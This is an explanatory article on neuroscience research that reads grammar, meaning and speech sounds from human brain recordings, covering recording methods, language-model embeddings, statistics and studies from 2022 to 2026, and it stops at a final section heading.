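# Reading grammar and meaning from single neurons during human speech: the NIH-funded study of June 2026

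## What was reported in June 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

On 17 June 2026, a team at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston reported in the journal *Nature* that the firing of single neurons in the human brain reflects the grammar, meaning and context of the words a person is about to say. Jing Cai led the study, and Sydney Cash and Ziv Williams supervised it. The team recorded hundreds of neurons in eight people with epilepsy while they talked freely with the researchers. The recordings came from the frontotemporal cortex, the outer layer of the brain at the front and sides, which includes the main language areas. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, funded the work and announced the findings the same day in *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026).

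The hospital's own summary, which Williams reviewed, followed on 26 June in *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* (Grant, 2026). An interview with Cai appeared on 8 July in *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks* (Dolan, 2026). The interest is easy to understand, because maps of the brain's language areas don't show what any one cell does when a person puts a sentence together. Researchers have drawn these maps in ever finer detail since the time of Paul Broca in the nineteenth century, as Sares points out in *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain*, but the maps show only regions.

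### What "decoding speech" means here

According to NIH, neuronal activity from just before the participants in the June study spoke predicted "many properties" of what they then said. A property here is a label, such as "noun" or "object of the verb". Suppose a speaker is about to finish the sentence "My sister sold her car". From the firing just before the last word, a model trained on these labels might predict better than chance whether a noun or a verb is coming, but it would not identify the word "car". Predicting labels is narrower than "decoding speech", a phrase common in news about brain recordings that can suggest a machine printing a sentence before the speaker says it.

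NIH also writes that the models could distinguish between similar words and phrases, which is a step closer to identifying words, but none of the accounts reports a word-for-word transcript made from brain activity. The researchers transcribed the conversations from sound recordings, then aligned the transcripts in time with the neurons' activity. Speech implants, which do turn brain activity into text or a synthetic voice, belong to a separate line of work. NIH's suggestion that brain activity may one day be used to infer speech-related thoughts is a hope for later research.

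### Spikes and local field potentials

A neuron sends signals by firing spikes, electrical pulses that each last about a thousandth of a second. A cell's spikes look much alike, so researchers mostly study their timing and number. The number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate. In an earlier study from the same hospital, *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) played sentences to patients and measured firing from 100 to 500 milliseconds after each word began. A cell that fires eight times in those 400 milliseconds has a rate of 20 spikes per second.

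Recording a single neuron takes a very fine electrode close to the cell, just as picking out one person's clapping takes a microphone close to that person. The electrodes that surgeons commonly use to trace epilepsy have contacts a few millimetres across, which pool the activity of many cells. Microelectrodes are wires about 10 to 50 thousandths of a millimetre thick, according to *Microelectrode Implantation in Human Insula*. Several neurons usually still lie within range of one tip, so researchers separate them by the shape of their spikes. This is called spike sorting, and the result is a single-neuron recording. Researchers can check the sorting by looking at spike timing. A neuron can't fire again immediately after a spike, so two spikes in very quick succession probably came from two cells. Jamali and colleagues kept a candidate cell only if at least 99% of its spikes were a millisecond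 or more apart.

The same electrode also picks up a slower signal, the local field potential. In the stadium, this would be the murmur of the crowd around the microphone. Lindén, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2011), in *How local is the local field potential?*, describe this signal as the low-frequency part of the recorded voltage, usually below 500 cycles per second. Most researchers think it mainly reflects activity at synapses, the contacts through which neurons receive signals from one another. A filter can separate it from the spikes. In some recordings, Jamali and colleagues kept the band from 300 to 10,000 cycles per second for spikes and the band from 0.5 to 500 for the local field potential.

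It is unclear how many cells contribute to a local field potential. Dolan speaks of thousands of nearby cells, while Lindén and colleagues called the number a matter of debate. Despite the name, most of the signal in many brain structures comes from more distant sources, according to *Local Field Potentials*. A local field potential is therefore a poor guide to what the cell beside the electrode is doing. This matters for the June study because its team compared local field potentials with single-cell activity at the same sites.

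A microelectrode array is a set of such fine electrodes in one device. The Transmitter's *Tracking single neurons in the human brain reveals new insight into language* describes two designs that are common in human research. The Utah array is a grid the size of a pencil eraser with up to 128 silicon needles, each with an electrode at its tip. The Neuropixels probe has hundreds of electrodes on a shank one centimetre long, and a single probe can record more than 100 neurons for tens of minutes during an operation. In describing the June study, NIH, the hospital and Dolan mention microelectrode arrays or very fine electrodes but do not name a model.

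### Why brain scans miss single cells

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual way to see a working human brain without surgery, measures changes in blood oxygen rather than spikes. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygenated blood, so fMRI can show that a group of neurons was active, but only after a delay and without identifying which neurons fired.

The delay alone is a serious problem for studying speech. The blood response peaks about four to five seconds after the event, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. By then, a person speaking at two or three words a second has said about ten more words. The response is also about three seconds wide, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, so the responses to neighbouring words overlap. Careful statistical analysis can recover some of the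 lost timing, but not the order of individual spikes.

Scanners are also limited in spatial detail. They divide the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and give one value for each. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* describes the best machines of 2004 as having voxels the size of a grain of rice, about 150,000 to a brain. Scanners have improved since, but small blood vessels serve whole groups of neighbouring cells, so even a better magnet cannot show detail finer than a few tenths of a millimetre, which is still many times the width of a neuron's body. Grids of electrodes laid on the surface of the brain solve the timing problem because they record voltage directly, but they also blend signals from many cells. UCSF's *The Intricate Machinery of Human Speech* estimates that the older methods record from tens of thousands of neurons at once, in a mixture that researchers do not really understand.

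### Why the recordings come from patients

An electrode that can isolate one neuron has to go into the brain, where it can cause infection or bleeding. Researchers therefore record from people who need brain surgery or implanted electrodes for medical reasons. According to The Transmitter, the neurosurgeons Arthur Ward and Louis Thomas made the first recording of a single neuron in an awake human about 70 years ago, using a fine glass tube inserted during an operation for epilepsy.

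Many of the participants are still people with epilepsy. When drugs fail to control their seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes and wait for seizures to happen, to find out where in the brain they begin. During the wait, patients are awake in a hospital bed, often with time to spare, and can talk. Other recordings take place in the operating theatre and are much shorter. Jamali and colleagues recorded from 13 patients who were receiving deep brain stimulators, and whose doctors had decided on surgery before anyone considered them for the study. In *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026) describe recordings from six British patients during planned operations to fit a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. They write that only a few centres in the United States had previously reported Neuropixels recordings in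 humans.

The accounts of the June study differ on why the arrays were implanted. NIH writes that the eight patients had them for epilepsy monitoring, separately from the study, and Dolan likewise calls them part of the patients' medical care. Sares writes that the patients agreed to have them put in so that the researchers could gather data. The second version has a precedent in the Belgian study *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, in which doctors placed research arrays in patients who were already due to have epilepsy monitoring. The doctors made no additional incisions for the study and discussed it with the patients at least six weeks before surgery. In both versions, the patients were in hospital because of their epilepsy, and the research was not the reason they needed an operation.

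Such participants are scarce. Florian Mormann of the University of Bonn had recruited 110 in 14 years, all with epilepsy that drugs could not control, according to The Transmitter's *Single-neuron recordings are helping to unravel complexities of human cognition*. He can record reliably from only about ten a year, and he expects that number to fall as doctors get better at locating seizures without surgery. Eight is therefore a normal number of participants for a study, and a large dataset from Bonn, *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie from 2,286 neurons*, has 29. But small groups make it harder to tell general features of human brains from individual peculiarities, and all eight participants had a brain disorder. Recording time is also short. The Transmitter's *How BCIs reveal the speaking brain* (2026) contrasts the brief hospital sessions of single-neuron studies with long-term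 implants, which allow recording in daily life.

### Words as lists of numbers

To look for a link between firing and meaning, researchers need to represent meaning as numbers they can compare with spike counts. They get these numbers from language models, programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, they tend to have similar embeddings.

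A toy version with two numbers per word is enough to show the idea. Let "rain" be (9, 1), "clouds" (8, 2) and "dad" (1, 9). Each pair is an arrow on a sheet of graph paper, and the usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. For "rain" and "clouds" it is

(9 × 8 + 1 × 2) / (√82 × √68) ≈ 0.99,

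and for "rain" and "dad" it is 18/82, or about 0.22. The computer has no idea what rain is, but it can work out that "rain" belongs nearer to "clouds" than to "dad". Jamali and colleagues use these same three words to explain their method, though their real embeddings had 300 numbers per word. The single numbers in a real embedding seldom have a meaning that a person could name.

A fixed embedding doesn't account for context, so "light" gets the same list of numbers in "turn on the light" and in "a light suitcase". Newer language models produce contextual embeddings, which change with the surrounding words, so the two uses of "light" get different lists. Researchers need contextual embeddings to find out whether a neuron's activity depends on the sentence as well as the individual word.

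### Encoding, decoding and chance

With numbers for the words and numbers for the firing, researchers can try to predict in either direction. An encoding model goes from words to brain activity. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate fits the rule

rate = 2 + 0.5 × (first number) + 0 × (second number).

The rule predicts 6.5 spikes per second for "rain", 6 for "clouds" and 2.5 for "dad". In practice the computer finds the weights, here 0.5 and 0, by fitting them to recorded data. Jamali and colleagues did this for 133 neurons, with 300 weights for each. A proper test uses words left out of the fitting, because a model with that many weights can match almost any data it was fitted to. If the predictions are accurate for those words, the weights give some idea of what the cell responds to. A selective neuron is one whose firing differs reliably between kinds of word, such as food words and all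 others.

Decoding goes the other way, from brain activity to words or their features. Jamali and colleagues sorted the words their patients heard into nine categories of meaning, including actions, food, animals and names. They trained a program to predict a word's category from the combined firing of the selective neurons. On words not used in training, its predictions were correct 31% of the time.

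Whether 31% is good depends on the chance level, the score that guessing would reach. With nine equally likely categories, a guess is right one time in nine, or 11%. Over 900 words, guessing would get about 100 right and the program about 279, which is a real gain but still leaves 621 words in the wrong category. On a yes-or-no question, where guessing gets half the answers right, 31% would be a failure. Unequal categories also change the score that can be reached without brain data. If 40% of the words in a conversation were nouns, a program that always answered "noun" would score 40%. To account for this, researchers often shuffle the labels many times and rerun the analysis to see how well the same method scores when no true link remains. In the 2024 study, fewer than one shuffle in a hundred did as well as the real data.

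Accounts of the June study describe both directions of prediction, sometimes switching between them without saying so. NIH describes decoding, which predicts language from firing, while Dolan describes control tests that used encoding, in which models predict firing from language. The difference affects how much researchers can learn about single neurons from a result. They can fit an encoding model to one neuron at a time to learn what its firing tracks. A decoder usually pools many neurons and can predict well even when each neuron alone carries very little information.

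## 2022 to 2025: language models matched to brain recordings of conversation

Both kinds of prediction need many examples. For a long time, researchers got them by playing the same sentences or asking for the same answers many times, and then averaged the recordings. Brain activity unrelated to the task differs from one repeat to the next, so averaging mostly cancels it out. Averaging 100 repeats reduces random noise to a tenth of its size without shrinking the response to the sentence.

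By 2022, scans and scripted tasks had shown that speaking and understanding use many of the same areas at the front and sides of the brain. One experiment used scripted questions to separate planning an answer from hearing the question and from speaking. According to Neuroscience News' *Study Reveals Brain Networks Enabling Human Conversation*, 95.5% of the electrodes that responded to planning lay in a single region, mostly in Broca's area and a neighbouring part of the frontal lobe. The same network was active when the patients prepared to speak in unscripted conversation. Researchers did not yet know whether this planning activity depended on the particular words.

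In free conversation, nothing repeats exactly, so researchers cannot average brain responses across repetitions. Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) found in *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts* that half the words in the conversations they recorded occurred only once per conversation, and that the others never recurred in exactly the same context. A speaker's facial movements also disturb most recordings of brain activity, as Christian Herff of Maastricht University explains in The Transmitter's *AI model helps decode brain activity underlying conversation*, and this is one reason earlier work dealt mainly with listening.

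Embeddings let researchers study words that are never repeated. "Rain" and "clouds" have similar embeddings, for example, so researchers can check whether the brain signals for the two words were also similar. They can use thousands of different words this way to test a single relationship between embeddings and brain signals.

### From a conversation to a correlation

Cai, Cash and Williams, who later led the June 2026 study, matched language models to local field potentials recorded during conversation. They posted a preprint in 2023 and a revised version, *Natural language processing models reveal neural dynamics of human conversation* (Cai, Hadjinicolaou and colleagues, 2024), the next year. *Nature Communications* published the final paper under the same title (Cai, Hadjinicolaou and colleagues, 2025). The Transmitter described the work as the first to record natural conversation with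 implanted electrodes, but the 2022 planning experiment had already included unscripted talk.

Fourteen people who already had electrodes deep in the brain for epilepsy monitoring took part. Each talked with an experimenter for about an hour, though the conversations ranged from 16 to 92 minutes. The electrodes gave 1,910 usable channels in 39 brain areas, each channel being the difference in voltage between two contacts. The researchers split every channel into five frequency bands, from 8 to 170 cycles per second, and measured the signal's strength in each. They also transcribed the conversations and aligned every word with the recording to the millisecond. On average, a participant spoke 2,728 words and heard 3,460, and the group's total was 86,637.

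The team then fed the transcripts to the small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. This version processes text in 12 layers. Each word starts with a fixed embedding. The first layer adjusts it according to the words that came before, the second layer adjusts the result, and so on. After the last layer, the embedding contains enough information about the preceding text for the model to predict the next word. The embedding therefore mostly reflects the word itself in the lower layers and more of the preceding text in the higher ones.

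GPT-2 produced 768 numbers in each of its 12 layers for every word in the conversation, or 9,216 numbers per word. Cai and colleagues correlated these with the brain signals. For example, if one channel's signal is stronger for words with a higher 300th number in layer nine, the channel and that number are positively correlated. This method is simpler than the encoding models described earlier because it takes the model's numbers one at a time.

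### A correlation of 0.12

A correlation, written *r*, is 1 or −1 when two quantities keep perfect step and 0 when neither helps to predict the other. Among the channels that passed the team's test for a reliable match, the average size of the correlation was 0.12 for speaking and 0.10 for listening. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that the two quantities have in common:

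0.12² = 0.0144, or about 1.4%.

For listening, the share is 0.10², or 1%. The number from GPT-2 left more than 98% of the word-to-word variation in a typical matching channel unexplained.

A link this weak can still be almost certainly real. If a channel had nothing to do with GPT-2, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of words. For 2,728 words that is 0.019, and 0.12 is about six times as large. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 5,300 times in 10,000 tosses, the result is six times the typical error away from an even split. The coin is almost certainly biased, even though it landed tails 47% of the time.

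That comparison makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because the researchers tested so many correlations. With 9,216 numbers from GPT-2 and five frequency bands, there were 46,080 for each channel. If all of these were independent, the largest correlation to arise by chance would be around 0.08 for an average participant. Many of GPT-2's numbers resemble one another, which lowers that figure, but brain signals also drift slowly from word to word, which raises it. The averages of 0.12 and 0.10 also cover only the channels that passed the test, not the whole brain.

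As their main safeguard, the team assigned the brain activity to words at random. The correlation fell to 0.02, about what chance would produce with a few thousand words, and far fewer channels passed the test. So the match depended on which word went with which stretch of brain activity. This doesn't show that the brain computes language as GPT-2 does, and the team told The Transmitter that they did not want to imply that the model was a replica of neural activity.

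### Sound, repetition and meaning

The loudness or pitch of a spoken word might affect brain signals regardless of the word's meaning. Cai and colleagues therefore checked whether the channels that matched the language model were especially sensitive to either. These channels responded to loudness and pitch about as much as the other channels did, so sound is a poor explanation for the match.

In another test, four of the participants listened to prepared sentences and repeated them. The average correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.09 for speaking and from 0.11 to 0.07 for listening, reducing the shared variation by half or more. The researchers concluded that the patterns reflected real conversation and not simply hearing and saying words. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team had picked these pairs of channel and model number for matching well in conversation, so some decline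 was likely in any second recording. The estimates of 0.09 and 0.07 are also rough, because the participants spoke and heard only about 235 words each in the repetition task. With that few words, chance alone gives an average correlation of about 0.05 when its sign is ignored.

The journal version added a better control for sound. According to *Neuroscientists use brain implants and AI to map language processing* (Dolan, 2025), participants also spoke and heard invented words that had the rhythm and sounds of English but no meaning, and the match with the model dropped sharply. Dolan reports the same 14 participants and more than 86,000 words for this version, but gives no correlation values. The figures of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.02 come from the 2024 preprint.

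The choice of language model made little difference to the general result. Cai and colleagues found at least as many matching channels with BERT, a model that uses the words both before and after a given word. Dolan reports that in the journal version, the share of matching sites rose with the model's complexity. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since reported a similar trend in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*.

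All these models work from text, so they contain no information about tone of voice, a limitation that Cai acknowledged to Dolan. *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis* (2025) instead used Whisper, which turns recorded speech into text and so provides embeddings for both sound and words. The study matched these embeddings to 100 hours of brain recordings from people in everyday conversation.

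### Later layers, and the overlap between speaking and listening

Cai and colleagues found that more channels matched the last six layers of GPT-2 than the first six, which should have matched best if the brain signals had depended only on individual words. The share rose from 12% for the first six layers to 14% for the last six during speaking, and from 14% to 18% during listening. During speech planning, it rose from 11.8% to 15.0% in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, but only from 9.1% to 9.9% in the frontal lobe. The team took this to mean that most of the activity reflected context beyond the word itself. The direction of the result supports them, but a gap of two to four percentage points is weak evidence for "most", since the early layers matched nearly as many channels.

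The areas where the most channels matched the model were unsurprising. During listening, the share was highest in the superior temporal cortex (23% on the left and 25% on the right), which lies next to the part of the brain that first processes sound. During speech planning, it was highest in the left precentral cortex (21%), which controls movement, including that of the mouth. A signal there before a word could reflect the word's meaning or just how to pronounce it.

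In total, 210 channels matched the model for speaking and 286 for listening, including 76 that matched in both. Those 76 are 18% of the 420 different channels (210 + 286 − 76), 36% of the speaking group and 27% of the listening group. The overlap was more than chance would produce. A strict count tends to understate sharing, because a channel that passes the test in one condition and narrowly fails it in the other counts as unshared.

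Brain scans suggest more overlap between speaking and listening, at least in some respects. Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025), in *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, scanned eight Japanese speakers for about three hours each while they talked with an experimenter about 27 topics. They matched the scans to a GPT model that received between one and 32 seconds of the preceding conversation. To test for a shared code, they fitted the model to scans of one activity, such as speaking, and used it to predict scans of the other. The predictions got worse but did not fail. In the language areas, the two codes were most alike when the model had only a few seconds of context, about the length of a word or a short sentence. In the parts they did not share, speaking depended more on short contexts and listening more on long ones.

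Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) scanned both partners in a conversation at the same time and found highly overlapping patterns for speaking and listening across the language areas. The difference in methods may partly explain why this result disagrees with the 18%. One block of a brain scan covers far more tissue than one electrode contact, so it can include separate speaking and listening sites and make them look like a single shared one.

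Cai and colleagues also studied what happened when participants switched between listening and speaking, which they did an average of 168 times per conversation. About 13% of channels changed their activity when a participant went from listening to speaking, and 12% in the other direction. Many of these channels also had activity that matched GPT-2. For instance, of the 210 channels that matched it during speaking, 84 changed as the participant began a turn. Some sites thus seem to be involved in both the content of speech and turn-taking.

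### Word content in the speaker before the word

Zada and colleagues recorded both sides of each conversation, whereas in the Boston recordings only one side had electrodes. Five pairs of epilepsy patients talked face to face while electrode grids on the surface of the brain recorded their activity. The researchers split each conversation into ten consecutive segments and fitted encoding models to nine of them, with GPT-2's contextual embeddings as input. They tested the predictions on the tenth and repeated this until every segment had served as the test. To follow the timing, they fitted separate models for 129 windows, each a quarter of a second long, from four seconds before a word began to four seconds after.

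Predictions were best about 250 milliseconds before a word began for the speaker, and about 250 milliseconds after it began for the listener. The researchers could also use the model fitted to the speaker's brain activity to predict the listener's, and the reverse, because the relationship between a word's embedding and brain activity was similar enough in the two people. The speaker's activity ran ahead of the listener's.

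Two people talking in the same room see each other's gestures and hear the same noises, which could make their brain signals rise and fall together. To address this, Zada and colleagues made every prediction from the transcript, which contains neither. The study's preprint, *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* (Zada, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), also reports that replacing the embeddings with lists of random numbers left almost no link between the two brains. An untrained GPT-2, which has the same structure but has learned nothing about language, gave a much weaker link than the trained one. Embeddings that ignore context did worse than contextual ones.

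The published paper adds a comparison between GPT-2's embeddings and two older ways of describing language. One marks each word's part of speech and its grammatical links to other words, and the other describes how the mouth forms the word's sounds. The embeddings predicted brain activity better than either. Because they also contain grammatical information, this result is not evidence against grammar in the brain. The embeddings blend everything GPT-2 has learned about a word, which makes them much harder to interpret than grammatical labels.

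A contextual embedding includes information about earlier words, so a match 250 milliseconds before a word could partly come from the word the speaker has just said. Zada and colleagues raise this point for the listener, whose activity begins to match the embedding before the word arrives. Their other explanation is that the listener predicts the word. The researchers chose their electrodes with context-free embeddings, which contain nothing about the previous word, so earlier words are unlikely to account for the whole result. Still, the timing of the peak leaves some doubt about exactly when a word's content first appears.

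### Successive layers at successive moments

In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested whether early and late layers of a language model match the brain at different times. Cai and colleagues had compared early and late layers but had not examined this timing. Nine epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded their activity. The researchers used GPT2-XL, a 48-layer relative of the smaller model used in the conversation studies. For each layer, they fitted encoding models at 161 delays, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after, and noted which delay gave the best predictions.

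In and around Broca's area, the early layers predicted best near the start of the word, and each later layer tended to predict best at a later time. The correlation between a layer's number and its best delay was 0.85. At the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe, the first layer's predictions peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer's about 400 milliseconds after. A region close to the first stages of hearing showed no such order.

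The 0.85 measures how closely the 48 layer numbers line up with the 48 peak delays, so it is not comparable to the 0.12 from the conversation study. A layer can peak at exactly the expected moment and still explain only a small part of the brain signal.

Goldstein and colleagues tested whether this order could arise simply because the early layers contain mostly the previous word and the late layers mostly the current one, with a gradual blend in between. They built 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last real ones in varying proportions. The real layers lined up with time better than the blends did. The result also held for Llama 2, a more recent model.

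The participants only listened, with no one to answer and no sentence of their own to plan, so the order may not apply to speaking. The comparison is also limited because GPT-2's layers are separate stages arranged one after another, while Goldstein and colleagues found the whole sequence within single brain areas, spread over time. They suggest that a network that reuses the same units from moment to moment might be a better model of the brain. They also cite work that casts doubt on whether each layer has one fixed linguistic function.

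In Broca's area the strongest match came from layer 22 of 48, and Yamashita and colleagues also found that the middle layers of their model did better than the first or the last. Together with the modest advantage of later layers in the Boston study, these results support the view that brain activity reflects words in context. But the deepest layers did not fit best overall, so the results give little reason to think that the last stage of a language model, which is closest to predicting the next word, has a special counterpart in the brain.

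### What field potentials could not show

A match with GPT-2 does not show what the brain signal represents, because one embedding mixes meaning, grammar and topic. In Mass General Brigham's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reveal the Neural Dynamics of Human Conversation*, Cai said the next step was to decode word meaning. Her team had already tried this in *Decoding semantics from natural speech using human intracranial EEG* (Pescatore, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They sorted the words spoken by 14 participants into ten groups by meaning, with "sisters" and "family" in the same group. They then predicted each word's group from the local field potentials just before the participant said it.

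The decoder predicted a word's group correctly 21% of the time, against a chance level of 10%. The same method could not identify which consonants a word contained, scoring 15.9% when chance was 15.1%. This partly addresses the concern that signals from the precentral cortex, one of the areas that contributed most, reflected pronunciation, because such signals should also have carried information about consonants. Pescatore and colleagues write that the decoder is still not accurate enough for any clinical use.

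Better statistics could probably raise that score, but they could not separate the signals that the electrode had mixed. If a few neurons beside the contact respond to family words while their neighbours respond to verbs, the field potential may show both faintly or show neither. The 76 channels that matched GPT-2 in speaking and listening are similarly ambiguous. The same neurons near those contacts may be active during both, or one group may be active when the person talks and a neighbouring group when the person listens. Telling these cases apart requires recording the spikes of individual neurons.

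## 2024: single neurons that follow speech sounds and word meanings

Between December 2023 and July 2024, *Nature* published three studies that recorded the spikes of individual neurons during speech. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, studied how people hear speech sounds. At Massachusetts General Hospital, Williams led one study of the sounds people were about to say and another of the meanings of words they heard. In all three studies, participants listened to prepared material or described pictures instead of conversing freely.

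Both Boston studies recorded from the back of the left middle frontal gyrus, a fold of the frontal lobe just above Broca's area. The patients were receiving deep brain stimulators for conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and the surgeons' route to their target passed through this fold. The fold contains parts of the brain's language network and of networks with other functions, so a neuron recorded there might not be involved in language.

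### Tungsten microelectrodes and Neuropixels probes

Jamali and colleagues, who studied word meaning, used two recording tools. In ten patients, they lowered up to five tungsten microelectrodes into the cortex in steps of 10 to 100 thousandths of a millimetre until they found spikes, and held the electrodes still for a few minutes to check that the signal was stable. They chose which neurons to record without first testing whether they responded to speech. Selecting neurons that did would have inflated the share of language neurons.

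In three other patients, a robotic arm lowered a Neuropixels probe into the cortex. Its shank is 0.07 millimetres wide and carries 960 contacts in a chequerboard pattern, of which 384 can record at once. The probe records at many depths at the same time, without having to be moved towards a cell as a tungsten electrode does.

The 18 sessions with tungsten electrodes yielded 133 neurons, an average of 5.4 per array in each session. The average per session was 7.4, so some sessions presumably involved more than one array. The three sessions with Neuropixels probes yielded 154 neurons, an average of 51.3 per session, but from only three people.

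Neuropixels recordings must also be corrected for movement, because the brain shifts slightly with each heartbeat and breath, which can carry a neuron from one contact to the next. The Boston team used the local field potentials to track this movement and realigned the recordings by computer. Recording also makes operations longer, by 30 minutes each in the British trial by Layard Horsfall and colleagues. The yield in that trial rose to 146 neurons as the team improved the procedure.

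### From a voltage to a list of cells

With either tool, researchers still have to sort the spikes into separate neurons. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes the usual procedure. The computer filters out the local field potential, then marks a spike wherever the voltage passes a threshold, typically three to five times the background noise.

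Estimating the noise takes some care. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, rises when a nearby cell fires many large spikes. The threshold would then rise as well, and the computer would miss smaller spikes from other cells. Rey and colleagues recommend using the median, which a few large values hardly affect:

noise = median size of the voltage / 0.6745.

The divisor comes from the bell curve, in which half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the average. If the median size is 6.7 microvolts, the noise is about 10 microvolts, and a threshold of four times the noise is about 40 microvolts.

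Next, the computer reduces the shape of every spike to a few numbers, which might describe its height and width. Spikes from one neuron should form a cloud when plotted as points on a graph, and the program looks for separate clouds. Closely spaced contacts make this easier, because two neurons' spikes that look alike at one contact may look different at the next if it is closer to one of the neurons.

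A sorting program may assign one neuron's spikes to another, which *Assessing cross-contamination in spike-sorted electrophysiology data* describes as a persistent problem. The check for spikes in very quick succession catches some of these errors, but Rey and colleagues point out that passing it does not prove that a cloud comes from one cell. Programs also miss neurons, especially those that seldom fire. An electrode should be able to detect about a hundred nearby cells, yet researchers usually report fewer than ten. In simulated recordings with up to 20 neurons, experts using a sorting program found about eight at most.

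The programs have improved since these studies. In *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) added spikes with known timing to real recordings and counted how many each program recovered. Kilosort4 did better than Kilosort2.5, the version used in San Francisco, and the Boston team had used an even older one. Buccino and colleagues also write that the field still lacks rigorous validation of its methods, and that a sorted "unit" may contain spikes from more than one neuron. So a unit that responds to two kinds of word may occasionally be two neurons sorted as one.

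### Neurons that respond to groups of speech sounds

Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, recorded from the superior temporal gyrus, the upper ridge of the temporal lobe. Their eight participants were having surgery for epilepsy or a brain tumour, and the researchers placed the Neuropixels probes in tissue that the surgeons were about to remove. The patients were awake and heard 110 different sentences, ten of them ten times each. The experiment took about eight minutes. Of the 685 neurons recorded, 420 (61%) responded to speech.

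Many of these neurons responded to a group of related sounds. Some fired more for "m" and "n", which speakers make by sending air through the nose, and others for sounds such as "b" and "t", which speakers make by blocking the air and then releasing it. Other neurons responded to a speaker's pitch or to the start of a sentence, whatever its first sound. One neuron's firing was therefore not enough to identify a word, or even a consonant, but the firing of several neurons with different responses could narrow down the possibilities.

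Leonard and colleagues fitted encoding models to predict each neuron's firing from 44 features of speech. The predictions were reliable for 287 neurons, but their average correlation with the actual firing was only 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation. For the best neuron, the correlation was 0.55, or 30% of the variation. Both correlations are higher than the average of 0.12 in Cai's conversation study, but the models left most of the variation in a typical neuron's firing unexplained.

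The dominant response was to pitch at four of the nine recording sites, to groups of consonants or vowels at another four, and to the start of speech after silence at one. Every site also had neurons that responded differently. The team named neuron 451 "Ray", after the author of *Fahrenheit 451*, according to The Transmitter's *Individual neurons tune to complex speech sounds and cues*. Ray responded to many features of speech, but most of all to certain vowels.

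One patient had previously heard the same sentences with electrodes on the surface of the brain, which allowed a comparison with this older kind of recording. For the 82 neurons with a significant match, the correlation between firing and the strength of high-frequency surface activity averaged 0.50. The match with the local field potential was weaker. High-frequency surface signals therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to the overall firing of the neurons below.

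### The sounds of a word before a person says it

The Boston study of speaking used Neuropixels probes to record 272 neurons in five patients. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Single-Neuron Recordings Show How the Brain Plans Speech*, the patients described pictures in a set form, such as "The mouse was being chased by the cat", and spoke 4,263 words in total. They did not hear the words first, so they were not just repeating them.

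Williams's team grouped speech sounds mainly by where in the mouth people make them. Speakers use the lips for "p" and "b", for example, and the back of the tongue for "k" and "g". The team then described each word with a list of ten numbers, one for each type of sound. "Like" and "bike" have similar lists because only their first sounds differ.

In the half second before a word, the firing of 127 neurons (47%) was related to the word's sounds. Of these, 56 (21% of all the neurons) responded to particular types of sound. One neuron might change its firing rate before words with "p" or "b", and another before words with "k" or "g".

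"God" and "dog" contain the same sounds, so the team also looked at order. Sixty-eight neurons (25%) changed their firing before certain syllables. They responded less when a word contained the same sounds in a different order, or when the sounds fell into two different syllables. The firing of 31 neurons (11%) depended on whether the word had a prefix or suffix, such as "re-" or "-ed". About half of the neurons that responded to any of these features responded to more than one. Imperfect spike sorting could explain some of this overlap, though probably not all of it.

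The team also trained a decoder to tell whether the next word would contain a given type of sound. It scored 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect decoder scores 1. Given one word with the sound and one without, it would pick the right one three times out of four. Finding the sound in running speech is much harder because most words don't contain it. If one word in ten had the sound, a decoder with this score might detect it in 68% of those words and wrongly report it in 32% of the others. Over 1,000 words, that would be 68 correct detections and 288 false alarms.

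The decoder could also have been picking up the previous word. People speak about three words a second, as Williams notes in Harvard Gazette's *The miracle of 'dog'*, so the half second before one word often includes much of the word before it. To check, the team left out cases in which the previous word contained the same type of sound. The score fell only slightly, to 0.72, and it was also 0.72 when the team used just the last 400 milliseconds before the word. The activity therefore seems to have reflected the coming word, at least in large part.

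The decoder did best for prefixes and suffixes about 405 milliseconds before the word, for individual sounds at 195 milliseconds and for syllables at 70. This fits a theory in which speakers first retrieve the meaningful parts of a word, then its sounds, and finally divide the sounds into syllables. Kirill Nourski of the University of Iowa, who was not involved, told The Transmitter that he would have expected sounds to come before prefixes and suffixes. Prefixes and suffixes led sounds by about three times the margin of error, but sounds led syllables by only about twice the margin, so the order of sounds and syllables is less certain.

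### Speaking and listening

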